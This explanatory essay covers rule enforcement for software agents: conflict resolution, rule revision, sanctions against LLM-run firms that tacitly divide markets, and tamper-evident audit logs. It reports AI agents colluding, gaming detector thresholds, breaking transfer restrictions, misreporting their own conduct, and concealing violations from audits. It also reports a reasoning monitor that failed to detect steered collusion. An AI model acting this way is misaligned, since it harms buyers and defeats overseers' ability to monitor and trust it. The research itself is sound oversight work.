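*Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions* (Li, 2014) automates the search for such cases. A designer writes each party's rules in a formal language, which software translates into a logic program. Given a sequence of events, the program computes what each party permits, requires and prohibits at every step. A conflict occurs when one party permits or requires an action that another prohibits at the same step. In the ice-cream example, the program would find the conflict only in a sequence that includes a slow robot.

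Once the parties have found a conflict between rules, they can resolve it by deciding which rule takes precedence. Not all the criteria that lawyers use to decide this work well between rivals. If the more recent rule wins, each firm has a reason to keep reissuing its own, and if the more specific one wins, each has a reason to write ever narrower exceptions. Rank works better, provided both firms accept the warehouse's rules as superior to their own.

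Ghoroghi ranks the rules in the example of the overheating office. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment. The 28°C ceiling is an entrenched rule, which no deal between two parties can override. The first cooling plan broke both the relaxed 27°C limit and the ceiling. The enforcer reported both violations but named the ceiling violation as decisive because entrenched rules outrank ordinary ones.

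A ranking can still fail when rules of the same rank conflict. Ghoroghi describes a heatwave that coincides with a chiller fault and a limit on the power supply, so no command can satisfy all the entrenched rules. The designers need to decide beforehand what the building should do in that case, and Ghoroghi leaves the question open.

The parties can also negotiate. In the office, the tenants' agent had agreed to the extra degree for any of that afternoon's plans that stayed within the 27°C limit. The operator's agent could therefore submit a revised plan without asking again, which helped it meet the grid's 60-second deadline.

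Negotiation has limits when the parties can misrepresent what they want. Ghoroghi cites a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose firm A holds the token for the aisle, firm B wants to buy the next turn, and each firm alone knows what the turn is worth to it. In general, no trading scheme can guarantee together that the turn goes to the firm that values it more, that neither firm expects to lose by taking part, and that nobody else has to add money. The warehouse could pay a subsidy. Ghoroghi interprets public grants for insulating rented homes as this kind of subsidy, because the landlord pays for the work and the tenant saves on the bills.

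Li's system revises the rules automatically. It treats each conflict as an example of what the rules must not produce, then uses a learning algorithm to find the smallest revision that removes it. This preserves more of the original rules than deleting one of them. But several revisions may be equally small. For example, adding either "unless the aisle is occupied" to A's contract or "unless the robot carries frozen goods" to the warehouse's rule ends the ice-cream conflict. Both revisions add one condition, but the second lets robots collide.

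Someone must choose whose rules the software may revise. In one of Li's case studies, the conflicting rules come from Facebook, European privacy law and American surveillance law. Software can propose an amendment to either law, but the legislature responsible for that law does not have to adopt it.

### Who may change the rules

Conflicts are one reason to revise a rule, and another is that the rule fails to achieve its purpose. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes a hypothetical 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h. Its designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it, but a car that obeys the limit needs 40. Raising the limit to 20 km/h cuts the trip to 30 minutes.

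A revision to a rule is a relaxation if every course of events that breaks the new rule also breaks the old one, while some that broke the old rule are now allowed. A strengthening is the reverse, and any other revision is an alteration. For example, if cars from the left go first on a narrow road, giving priority to cars from the right instead is an alteration. This might help if heavy traffic from the left causes a long queue on the right.

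Dell'Anna and colleagues propose a program that monitors the system's objectives and revises the rules while the system runs. They give definitions and examples but no experiments, and they assume perfect monitors. They also suggest cutting a speeding fine from €10,000 to €5 so that more drivers will break the limit and arrive on time. Raising the limit seems better, because under the lower fine, drivers who obey the limit still have a slow trip and those who break it pay for doing what the designer wants.

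A program with one owner needs only that owner's objectives. In the warehouse, a new priority rule that shortens A's queue may lengthen B's, so the firms need rules about who may change what. King's software checks new rules against higher-level ones, such as a human rights charter. King separately treats rules of procedure, which determine whether an attempted change takes effect at all. A good bill that never passed is not law, and a parliament can follow its procedure and still enact a law that violates the charter. King represents the procedures formally, for example by stating that a vote for a change counts as enacting it. Software can then work out which rules are in force, even when one change affects the conditions for the next.

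The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users could help change, monitoring, penalties that started small, and low-cost ways to settle disputes. As Ghoroghi reports, Jeremy Pitt and colleagues showed in 2012 that software designers can turn Ostrom's principles into formal axioms and implement them in electronic institutions. In the warehouse, the software could give the token only to registered firms and accept a new priority rule only after both firms had voted for it.

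Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules, and Ghoroghi applies them to the office building. Day-to-day rules include the temperature range. Collective-choice rules govern how the parties may change the day-to-day rules, and one of them allows the tenants' agent to sell one degree. Constitutional rules set the limits of that power. The agent can change the temperature range by recording its consent, but changing the 28°C ceiling requires advance notice, the consent of every class of party and a person's approval.

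Ghoroghi adapts a criterion from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock to decide which rules deserve this protection. Designers should entrench a rule if the worst harm from leaving it easy to amend exceeds the worst harm from making it rigid. The harm from easy amendment usually falls on people who are absent when the others make a deal. By this test, the warehouse should entrench "one robot at a time", because a crash would also damage the goods of customers who have no vote. A and B can safely bargain over who goes first.

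Ghoroghi's proposal is a research agenda, with twelve open questions and no experiments. Besides running buildings, it covers negotiations over renovation and how city infrastructure responds to shocks such as sudden surges in demand. One of its proposed first steps is a public simulator in which software agents bargain over renovations. Ghoroghi argues that earlier electronic institutions could represent rules about changing rules, but lacked a theory of which rules should be hard to change.

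### Changing a rule while agents are acting

Suppose a 250-kilogram robot enters the aisle at noon, when there is no weight limit. A minute later, the warehouse bans robots over 200 kilograms. If the enforcer applies the ban at once and orders the robot to stop, the robot blocks the aisle for everyone.

A simple solution is to judge each trip by the rules in force when it began. The enforcer stamps the robot's entry permit with the version number of the rules and keeps that version until the last robot with that stamp has left. Ghoroghi's office uses a similar idea for payment. The grid pays for a reduction in power use, and the enforcer fixes the baseline at the time of the request, so the operator cannot inflate the reduction by using extra power beforehand.

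If the warehouse made the change because the floor is cracking, old permits are a bad idea and the new rule has to apply immediately. But the enforcer should first check that each robot has a lawful way out, as a lookahead enforcer does before it admits a vehicle. The warehouse could add an exception that lets the heavy robot leave by the shortest route. When there is no emergency, the warehouse can announce the ban in advance and start it only after the longest current trip ends.

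Relaxing a rule cannot make a lawful plan unlawful, but it can disrupt a plan that relied on other agents obeying the old rule. If a robot starts across a lane assuming that traffic moves at no more than 15 km/h, suddenly raising the speed limit to 20 km/h may cause a crash. The enforcer should therefore announce relaxations in advance too.

All the enforcers also need to use the same version of the rules. Under law-governed interaction, A's and B's enforcers could not exchange the token while only one of them had the update, because their laws would not match. This is safe but causes delay, most of which the firms can avoid by agreeing on a time to switch. Ghoroghi would keep the rules under version control and record every amendment, because entrenching a rule is pointless if someone can quietly change the software that enforces it.

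### The power of whoever runs the enforcer

Control of the enforcer may matter more than a careful amendment procedure. In the office, the enforcer has a 1.2-degree margin of error, so it rejects any plan with a predicted peak above 26.8°C. If the company running the enforcer raised the margin to 2 degrees, the limit would fall to 26°C, the ordinary upper limit. The tenants' right to sell an extra degree would then be worthless, even though nobody had amended a rule.

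Ghoroghi accepts that an institution able to block commands "holds real power" and proposes several checks on it. The enforcer must derive its margin from the model's past errors and log them, along with the model's version and calibration dates. A party that considers a refusal wrong can appeal to an independent body, where people decide the case. The rules must also specify who pays for the enforcer's mistakes: the owner, the company that maintains the model, or a fund to which all the agents' owners contribute.

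An agent that is told the exact margin can submit plans that only just pass and look for weaknesses in the model. Ghoroghi suggests limiting resubmissions and publishing the method for calculating the margin instead of a fixed number. Even perfect records of the rules would not reveal a false sensor reading or a command sent directly to the equipment, so the building also needs authenticated sensors and equipment that accepts commands only from the enforcer.

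These checks make abuse easier to detect, but they leave the power in one place. Separate enforcers would divide it, but if any of them can block an action, each party gains a veto. A firm could use its veto to demand payment from the other. This may be acceptable in the warehouse because the firms have similar standing and can take their business elsewhere.

The office tenants are in a weaker position. They may not have chosen the agent that represents them, and they cannot easily leave an overheated office or prove on the spot that a sensor is faulty. Ghoroghi therefore relies mainly on the entrenched ceiling to protect them, with compensation as a supplement. Setting the ceiling at 28°C is still a political choice, according to Ghoroghi, and the tenants' protection depends on whether they have a say in it.

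## Penalties for violations that cannot be prevented

A gate can refuse a command that would overheat an office, because that one command does the harm. Other harms result from a series of actions that are each lawful. Suppose two firms both sell products A and B. One firm stops making B, and soon the other stops making A. Each firm is free to choose what it makes, and might drop a product that is expensive to produce. But if each stays out of the other's market in return for the other doing the same, buyers face two monopolies instead of competition. Economists call this tacit collusion when the firms never discuss it.

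Firms can divide a market through production orders that are each lawful, so a gate that checks orders before they reach the market would have no unlawful order to block. It could refuse every order that leaves out a product, but the enforcer would then be deciding what firms produce, and it would block firms with an honest reason to specialise. The alternative is to accept the orders, look for the pattern over many rounds, and penalise the firms enough to make dividing the market unprofitable.

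### How large the penalty must be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which even a purely selfish firm would rather compete:

pS ≥ Δπ

Δπ is the extra profit per round from dividing the market, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction within the monitoring period, and S is the firm's expected loss from a sanction, through fines and time shut out of the market.

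Their experimental market gives an example. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity of it on sale. Firm 1 can make a unit of A for 40 and a unit of B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the other way round. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of its more expensive one. Both prices are 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800, so Δπ is 356.

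The experiment used fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit. For a firm earning 1,800, the condition gives these minimum detection rates:

| Fine | Loss if caught (S) | Detection probability needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 630 | 56% |
| 75% | 1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | 1,800 | 20% |

If the enforcer catches the pattern 30% of the time, a 35% fine costs the firm 189 on average, and dividing the market still pays. A 75% fine costs 405 on average, so dividing the market no longer pays.

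The condition has to compare the penalty and the gain over the same period. An enforcer may need five rounds to tell a lasting pattern from a coincidence. By then the firm has gained 1,778, so a fine of 1,350 would be too small even if it were certain to be imposed.

### The market-division experiment

In the January 2026 experiment, language models ran the two firms. Each round, a model received the recent prices, quantities and profits, along with its own notes from earlier rounds. It then decided how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The models could not send each other messages.

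Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, which had no rules, the models were told only to maximise long-run profit. The second added a written prohibition to their prompts, banning them from coordinating output, leaving products to a competitor or restricting production to raise prices. The prohibition also stated that their decisions might be monitored, but firms faced no penalty for ignoring it. In the third, software could fine and suspend firms.

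Three of the six model configurations used the same model for both firms (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three paired two of these models. Each configuration had 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

The enforcement rules were in a governance graph, a published file that lists every status a firm can have, every permitted change of status, and the penalty that comes with each change. The enforcer can make only the changes in the file, so it cannot invent a penalty. Changing a fine requires publishing a new file.

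A separate program, the detector, applied fixed thresholds to the quantities each round. It looked for four signals:

- Both firms change their output in the same direction at once.
- The gap between the firms' quantities stays small for several rounds.
- One firm has a very large share of a product.
- A firm puts most of its output into one product.

When the signals crossed the thresholds, the detector opened a case and the enforcer moved the firm along this ladder:

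| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | A fine of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a $200 minimum | Several rounds of improvement, or credits |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Expires after that time |

A firm earned a credit by improving for two consecutive rounds and could spend it to lower its fine by one level. It could hold up to three credits, which lost their value over ten rounds.

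Starting with a warning makes sense for a norm about patterns of behavior, because the first signs are weak and a warning does no harm to an innocent firm. Suspension is much more drastic. In a market with two firms, suspending one leaves the other as the only seller, the outcome the norm is meant to prevent. The enforcer refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough, and carried out only 12.

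How a firm can end a penalty matters as much as the penalty itself. A firm fined 100% of its profit earns nothing whether it competes or colludes, so it has a reason to start competing only if doing so will end the fine.

The ladder depends on software that applies every penalty automatically, but other designs leave sanctions to the agents. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends a programming language so that sanctions are separate rules with their own conditions. In its example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine, and Bob has two seconds to apply it. If Bob doesn't, the next sanction removes him from the system. The emergency condition is part of the sanction rather than the norm, so if Alice fails during an emergency, she has still violated the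 norm but isn't fined.

The enforcement process Yan and colleagues adopt also includes a component that checks whether earlier sanctions changed behaviour and another that revises the rules. The January experiment ran without either. Its designers had tried several versions of the graph beforehand, and they kept the best one unchanged during the run.

### The results

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). The score combines two measures, each relative to the level that competition would produce. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm splits its output between products, and concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. For example, a run reaches tier 4 if a firm's specialisation is more than 150% above the competitive level.

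| Firms run by | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **Mean tier, all runs** | **3.10** | **3.02** | **1.82** |
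| **Runs with severe collusion** | **50%** | **44.4%** | **5.6%** |

The written prohibition made little difference on average, although Grok-4 Fast clearly improved and GPT-5 Mini did worse than with no rules. Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If enforcement had no effect, all six would change in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time, the lowest figure six comparisons can give.

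Reading the rules was not enough to make the firms comply. The enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, and the first sanction took effect around round five on average. These results are consistent with the deterrence condition but do not test it, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no estimate of p or S for these runs.

### Does a lower tier mean less collusion?

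The tier is calculated from the same two measures that the detector monitors, concentration and specialisation. The experiment therefore shows that firms specialise less when specialising is expensive, which is weaker evidence about collusion.

Firms can divide a market and still leave buyers better off than under competition. The experiment replicated an earlier one in which firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This split would count as severe collusion, because specialisation is more than 220% above the competitive level. But with 85 units of each product on sale, buyers pay 57.50, less than the competitive price of 63.33. Each firm earns about 1,438 a round, slightly less than it would by competing.

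The profit figures raise the same doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run. Competing firms would together earn 2,889 a round, so they would earn the same amount in about 27.6 rounds. One of the published notices is from round 25, so at least one run lasted that long. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the ungoverned firms earned less on average than they would have by competing. The paper also gives a "profit excess" of 26.63, but this appears to compare the profit of a whole run with that of a single competitive round.

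The firms may also have adjusted to the thresholds. A fined firm can get relief once concentration falls to 0.65, which is 21% above the competitive level and lets the larger seller keep about 77% of the market for a product. Under enforcement, average concentration was 18% above the competitive level. This is consistent with some firms moving only as far as they had to, but the runs varied too much to be sure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues concede that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming and that their market is narrow, with two firms, no contracts and no way for competitors to enter.

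The comparison with the written prohibition is also uneven. Before the main runs, the designers screened several versions of the governance graph and dropped those that failed to reduce severe market division, but they describe no similar search for the best wording of the prohibition. The screening doesn't invalidate the result, because the main runs were new.

A detector that looks for intent in the models' written reasoning, instead of monitoring quantities, may not work. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers changed a model's internal activations to make it price more or less competitively. Its profits ranged from almost the competitive level to 78% of the way to the monopoly level, but a second model that read its reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout.

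### Separating fines from advice

Besides any fines, firms under enforcement received a notice each round that listed what the detector monitored, gave both firms' status, and advised them to "diversify across commodities". In one example from round 25, a firm learned that penalties were being applied at 100% of its profits, although its most recent penalty was in round 11. The notices could have changed behaviour even in rounds without a fine.

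In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested warnings and penalties separately. Two firms run by the model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. An index measured the average price, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price. With no intervention, the index was 0.569. A prompt warning that the market was monitored lowered it to 0.242, and a hidden penalty lowered it to 0.080.

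The hidden penalty, subtracted from a firm's profit every round, was the probability of detection multiplied by the firm's accumulated overcharge. In terms of the deterrence condition, the firm paid pS every round instead of occasionally paying S. The models saw only their reduced profits, with no explanation, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. This is good evidence that a penalty can work without advice. However, each figure comes from only seven runs, and prices stayed above the competitive level in three of the seven with the penalty. The regulator also knew the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

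Garra also found that the penalty mattered less than the prompt, which the owner still writes even when an enforcer penalises the results. The figures above are for a prompt that told the models not to undermine profitability. A different prompt, which mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, gave an index of −0.166 with no intervention.

The strongest contrary result comes from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, in which a language model acting as a "warden" set fines for two firms run by a small version of DeepSeek-R1. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the fines lowered the firms' profit only from 0.442 to 0.393, a change well within the margin of error. With three firms, profit rose from 0.154 to 0.308, though the margins of error overlap.

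The deterrence condition can explain the failure with two firms. Collusion raised a firm's profit from 22.30 to 27.36 a round, a gain of about 18% of its profit when colluding. Fines averaged only about 4% of profit, because the warden was told to fine as little as possible. They also followed no published schedule, so a firm could not work out how to avoid them.

### When a written ban is enough

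Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions "do not reliably bind" when agents are optimising for profit. Later results suggest that this depends on the model and the rule. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.202 to 0.000, with prices almost exactly at the competitive level. The same instruction confused the small DeepSeek model. Its profits fell, as they would with less collusion, but its average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, so firms and buyers were both worse off.

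A written rule also worked well in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). An agent had a confidential file and could complete a task within its own organisation or send the file to a more attractive outside specialist, which required approval. Agents broke this restriction in 46 of 384 episodes with no rule, in 27 with a brief rule, and in none with a detailed rule explaining that relabelling or reformatting the file did not lift the restriction. A software check that relied on the file's current label allowed 22 violations, because agents could change the label first.

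A model can recognise sending a file as forbidden because it is a single act, whereas dividing a market takes more than one production order. Obeying also meant giving up little in Abdullah X's study, where the approved outside route was worth 9 points and the forbidden one 10. By contrast, a firm that gives up a divided market loses about a fifth of its profit. A clear ban on a specific act may need little enforcement if the lawful alternative is nearly as good.

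### Markets with more than two firms

Collusion is easiest between two firms, since each has only one rival to track. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that adding more competing language models broke up collusion, and that differences between firms weakened it. Prices were 22% above the competitive level when the firms were alike, 10% when some were more patient than others, and 7% when some had better data. But a larger model paired with a smaller one kept colluding, because one led and the other followed. The three mixed pairs in the January experiment also colluded about as much as the matched ones.

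An enforcer may therefore have less to do in a market with many different firms, but detection could be harder there. The detector has only one pair to compare in a market of two firms, but 190 pairs in a market of 20, where a few coincidences are likely in any round.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) adapted the governance graph to a barter market with 18 agents. Agents could cheat by taking goods in a trade without delivering anything in return. An agent that cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades received a warning, then rising fines, then a three-round suspension. Ng and Shen gradually added 16 agents that always cheated. Under the governance graph, honest agents accumulated 1,288 points each over 200 rounds, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk to each other.

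A mediator did better, at 1,556 points. If both sides handed it a trade, this software carried out the exchange so that neither could cheat. Costly sanctions, where agents had to pay to punish others, came last at 685, because each agent preferred to let others pay. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the results support using penalties only where blocking is impossible. A mediator that holds both sides' goods can prevent cheating in a trade because the cheating is one identifiable act, but it has no equivalent way to stop two firms from quietly leaving each other's markets.

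### A stronger test

A better experiment would combine the January market with Garra's separation of penalties from messages. Some firms would receive only fines, some only notices, some both and some neither. The main outcome would be the price buyers pay, which the detector would not have access to.

The test should also check whether the firms deter each other from competing. In a divided market, firm 1 could earn an extra 200 in one round by making 20 units of firm 2's product. If firm 1 holds back because firm 2 would retaliate, the division is collusive. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) examines this question for language models in markets. It is easier to answer for software than for people because, as Garra notes, researchers can reset the agents to an earlier point and change one thing. They could make firm 1 enter firm 2's market once and see whether firm 2 punishes it.

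Finally, the experiment should measure how often the enforcer penalises innocent firms. If each firm's expensive product cost 70 to make instead of 50, competition alone would lead each firm to make 60 units of its cheap product and none of the other. This is what the colluding firms do in the original example. An enforcer that kept the same thresholds would probably fine both firms even though they had not colluded.

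## Audit trails that others can check

A firm fined for dividing a market will want to check the evidence against it. It needs an audit trail and, if the enforcer's owner can edit that trail, a way to detect the edits. The same problem arises in the warehouse if A suspects that the lock favours B's robots. The lock's owner cannot settle the matter with a file that only the owner can read and change.

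### What an entry must contain

Suppose one of A's robots requests entry to the aisle while one of B's is inside, and the lock refuses. An entry in the log should hold at least the following:

| Field | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Robot A-7, software version 4.2 | To find the robot that needs repair |
| Controlling party | Firm A | To know who must answer for it |
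| Time | 09:14:03 by the lock's clock, entry 5,102 | To put events from both fleets in order |
| State consulted | Count is 1; last exit signal at 09:09:40 | To tell a wrong rule from a faulty sensor |
| Rule version | Version 12 | To judge the request by the rules then in force |
| Decision | Entry refused, aisle occupied | To check that the lock applied the rule |
| Effect | Gate stayed shut | To check that the gate obeyed the lock |

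Designers can easily forget to record the state. If B's robot had already left and a dirty sensor missed its departure, the lock applied the right rule to wrong data. An entry containing only "refused" would look the same whether the sensor was right or wrong. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes an enforcer that writes its decisions to a store where nobody can overwrite old entries. Each record links to the records it came from, so a reviewer can trace why an action was blocked.

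The effect often comes later than the decision, so it usually needs its own entry that refers back to the decision's entry. Faramesh's authorisation records, for example, don't cover what happens after the decision.

Refused actions belong in the log too. Suppose A and B each make 100 requests, and the lock refuses 30 of A's and 5 of B's. A log of completed trips shows 70 for A and 95 for B, but it would show the same if A had asked less often. If A alleges bias, both A and the warehouse need the refusals to argue their side. Refusals can also reveal an agent that submits one slightly altered plan after another until something passes. An agent stuck in a loop may produce thousands of identical refusals, but the log can store those as one entry with a count.

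With language models, the log can also include the agent's written reasoning. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents chose suppliers under a rule that required certification. In 96% of the 6,743 violations, the agent's reasoning mentioned the rule, and an auditor could search the log for those mentions. In the other 4%, roughly 270 cases, the reasoning mentioned only cost, quality or delivery. The models that broke the rule least often were not the ones with the fewest violations of this second kind, so choosing a model that rarely breaks rules does not ensure that an auditor can find its violations by searching its reasoning.

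Agents have also given false accounts of their own conduct, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) calls such self-reports a weak safeguard. Its experimenters kept the record of all actions where the agents could not reach it. The entries in the table above should likewise come from the lock and its sensors, with the robot's explanation attached as a statement by an interested party.

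### Connecting an agent to a party

A name like "Robot A-7" works for a robot that has a number painted on it and cannot duplicate itself, but a software agent can run as a thousand copies, each working for a different person. Chan and colleagues therefore propose giving each instance its own identifier, where an instance is one running copy with its own user, tools, memory and history of interactions. The identifier would also carry information about the instance, such as a certificate listing the tools it may use.

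The identifier must still be traceable to a person or company. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, which involves checking who the person or company is and then linking that identity to the instance or its actions. Banks already check their customers' identities, but many websites have only a pseudonym for each user, and no comparable system exists for two agents that deal with each other directly. The link can also be lost, because anyone who copies a document can remove a name stored alongside it, and some watermarks can be removed too.

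A digital signature is more reliable. The agent signs each message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This proves which key signed the message, but not which agent used it if the owner gave several agents the same key or someone stole it.

Weak identifiers also let one party pose as many. If firm A could register a hundred fictitious firms, it could outvote B on every new priority rule. One agent may also have several responsible parties, such as an employee who used it, a manager who reviewed its work and their employer. An entry can list all three with their roles, but this doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

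### A hash chain with three entries

Suppose A's enforcer keeps the log of A's trips, and the warehouse charges for any trip longer than 300 seconds. A's robots make three trips, lasting 20, 600 and 35 seconds. A would avoid the charge by changing 600 to 60 in the log.

A hash chain makes this kind of change detectable. The software calculates a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Real systems use complicated functions, but a toy rule that a reader can check by hand illustrates the principle. For each entry, the software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the length of the trip and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 11.

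| Trip | True log | Fingerprint | Altered log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 × 7 + 20 = 97 | 97 | 11 × 7 + 20 = 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 97 × 7 + 600 = 1,279 | 79 | 97 × 7 + 60 = 739 | 39 |
| 3 | 79 × 7 + 35 = 588 | 88 | 39 × 7 + 35 = 308 | 08 |

If A changes only the 600, the entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint, 79. A can hide this by recalculating that fingerprint and all the later ones, but then the log ends in 08 instead of 88. Anyone who wrote down 88 after the third trip will notice. If nobody outside A wrote it down, the altered log shows no sign of the change, so the chain protects B only if A has to hand over a fingerprint from time to time.

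The toy rule is also far too weak, because A could enter 100 seconds for the second trip and still get 79. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, produces one of 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry that gives the same fingerprint.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built such chains into a system for computers whose owners may not trust each other. Their formula is:

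h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

H is the hash function and h_k is the fingerprint of entry k. The entry has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k (such as "message sent") and content c_k, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The computer signs s_k and h_k and sends them to others. In the aisle, a signed note with the numbers 3 and 88 would commit A to all three entries, because no different history leads to the same fingerprint under a proper hash function.

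### What the chain misses

A chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since their owner committed to them. If A's enforcer never records the 600-second trip, the 20- and 35-second trips still form a valid chain.

An omission from a log can be exposed only if someone else holds evidence of the missing event. In PeerReview, the sender attaches a signed fingerprint to every message, and the receiver has to send one back. If either side later leaves the message out of its log, the other can produce the signed receipt. Neither side can invent a received message, because the log entry would need the other's signature. A robot that rolls into an open aisle sends no message, so the warehouse would need a gate or a camera that issues its own receipts.

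A can also delete entries from the end of the log. If A removes the third entry, the first two still fit together. B can prove the deletion if it has received the signed fingerprint 88, but not if the last one it received was 79. A firm that sends a fingerprint after every trip can delete much less without detection than one that sends one only at midnight.

The most awkward case is a party that keeps two logs. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a server with ten units of storage promises eight to one client and five to another, and shows each client a log with only that client's request. Both logs are valid chains that show correct behaviour, so neither client can detect the problem alone.

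PeerReview handles this by assigning each computer a set of witnesses, which are other computers in the system. Clients forward the signed fingerprints they receive from a server to its witnesses. A witness takes the earliest and latest fingerprints and asks the server for every log entry between them. If the server kept a single log, all the other fingerprints will match those entries. If some don't match, the server kept more than one log, and its signatures on the fingerprints are the proof. B and the warehouse owner could serve as witnesses for A, and A could be a witness for B.

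Checking by witnesses fails if all of a dishonest computer's witnesses are also dishonest. In a system of 1,000 computers, of which at most 10% are dishonest, each computer needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one is honest. If each computer instead has nine randomly chosen witnesses, a formula from Haeberlen and colleagues gives a chance of about one in a million that any computer has only dishonest witnesses.

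### Replaying another party's log

An accurate log can still record a violation, so somebody has to check its contents. PeerReview's witnesses do this using a reference copy of the program that the logged computer should be running, rather than a written list of rules. A witness loads a saved state from the log into its copy, feeds in the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. Any difference proves a fault, and other computers can repeat the check.

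A computer that doesn't answer is harder to judge, because it may be breaking the protocol or just slow. PeerReview marks it as "suspected" until it responds, and other computers can refuse to deal with it in the meantime. A computer is marked as "exposed" only when there is proof that it broke the protocol. One that follows the protocol can therefore be suspected for a while, but nobody can produce valid proof against it.

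Haeberlen and colleagues tried this on a video stream that 100 clients passed on to one another, with two witnesses for each client. One client received the video without forwarding any of it, so the witnesses exposed it and the other clients stopped sending to it. When the client instead forwarded data only after a challenge, it still received most of the video but had to send more data than an honest client.

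The checks added substantial computation and network traffic. A file server with two witnesses handled about a third of its normal load, since it had to replay two other servers' work besides doing its own. Postponing the replay to quiet hours restored almost full speed during short bursts but also delayed detection. For an email service with five witnesses per computer, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. PeerReview also relies on witnesses to do all this work, and *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents a successor for systems whose members are selfish.

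Replay cannot detect a false input. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, and its program processes the false reading correctly. Replay also checks behavior only against the program as written. If a storage network lets members choose how much space to contribute and accepts zero, a member who contributes nothing passes every audit.

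### Why language models are harder to replay

Replay requires that the same state and inputs always produce the same outputs. Engineers can usually arrange this for ordinary software. If a program uses random numbers, they record the seed that generates them, and if it depends on the time, they record the time of each event.

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it computes. Recording the random seed helps only if the witness can reproduce those probabilities exactly. Rounding differences, which may depend on the hardware or on the other requests a computer is processing, can change one word and then everything after it. The witness also needs the model, which the provider may keep secret or have retired by the time of the audit.

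A witness with access to the model could run it many times and count how often it chooses the recorded action, but the count is weak evidence. If a model takes some action once in 1,000 runs on average, 100 replays will miss it about 90% of the time, so failing to reproduce the action doesn't show that the log is false.

A better approach is to treat the model's output as an input to the replay. The provider signs the text that the model produced, the log stores it, and the witness replays only the ordinary software around the model, including the enforcer. The witness can prove that the lock handled A's request correctly, but must rely on the provider's signature for what the model wrote. This is enough for a norm about entering the aisle, which concerns what A's robot did and not whether its model would do it again. It is less helpful to a regulator who wants to know why an agent turned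 down a loan.

### When more auditing means better concealment

Auditors rarely have time to replay everything, so they check a sample. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into concealing it. The provider, the company that trains and runs the agent, sets the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty.

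In an invented example of the model, an agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 100 if an audit detects it. An audit detects an unconcealed violation 90% of the time, but the agent can reduce that to 20% by spending 2 on concealment.

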